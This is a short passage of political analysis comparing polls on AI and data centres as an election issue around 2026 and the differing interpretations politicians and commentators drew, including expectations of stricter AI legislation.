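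The climate campaign group Climate Power claimed that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, citing a Hart Research poll (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). A month before the election, AP-NORC asked all adults whom they trusted more to handle AI, and Democrats led by only 2 points. The polls used different samples and asked different questions, and voters can prefer a party on data centres without preferring it on AI in general.

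Politicians and campaigners soon interpreted the results in line with their own views. Casar called them an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in American politics, Miller and colleagues report. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies concluded that Americans reject the alliance of "Big AI and Big Government", which sounds more like a conservative view than a Democratic one. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, was more cautious. He named the Iran war and its effects at home as top factors and said only that the party's association with "runaway AI" wasn't helping (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*).

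These interpretations can affect policy even if they are wrong about why people voted. A senator who believes that voters punished the AI industry's allies may support stricter rules. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after the losses, and thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely.
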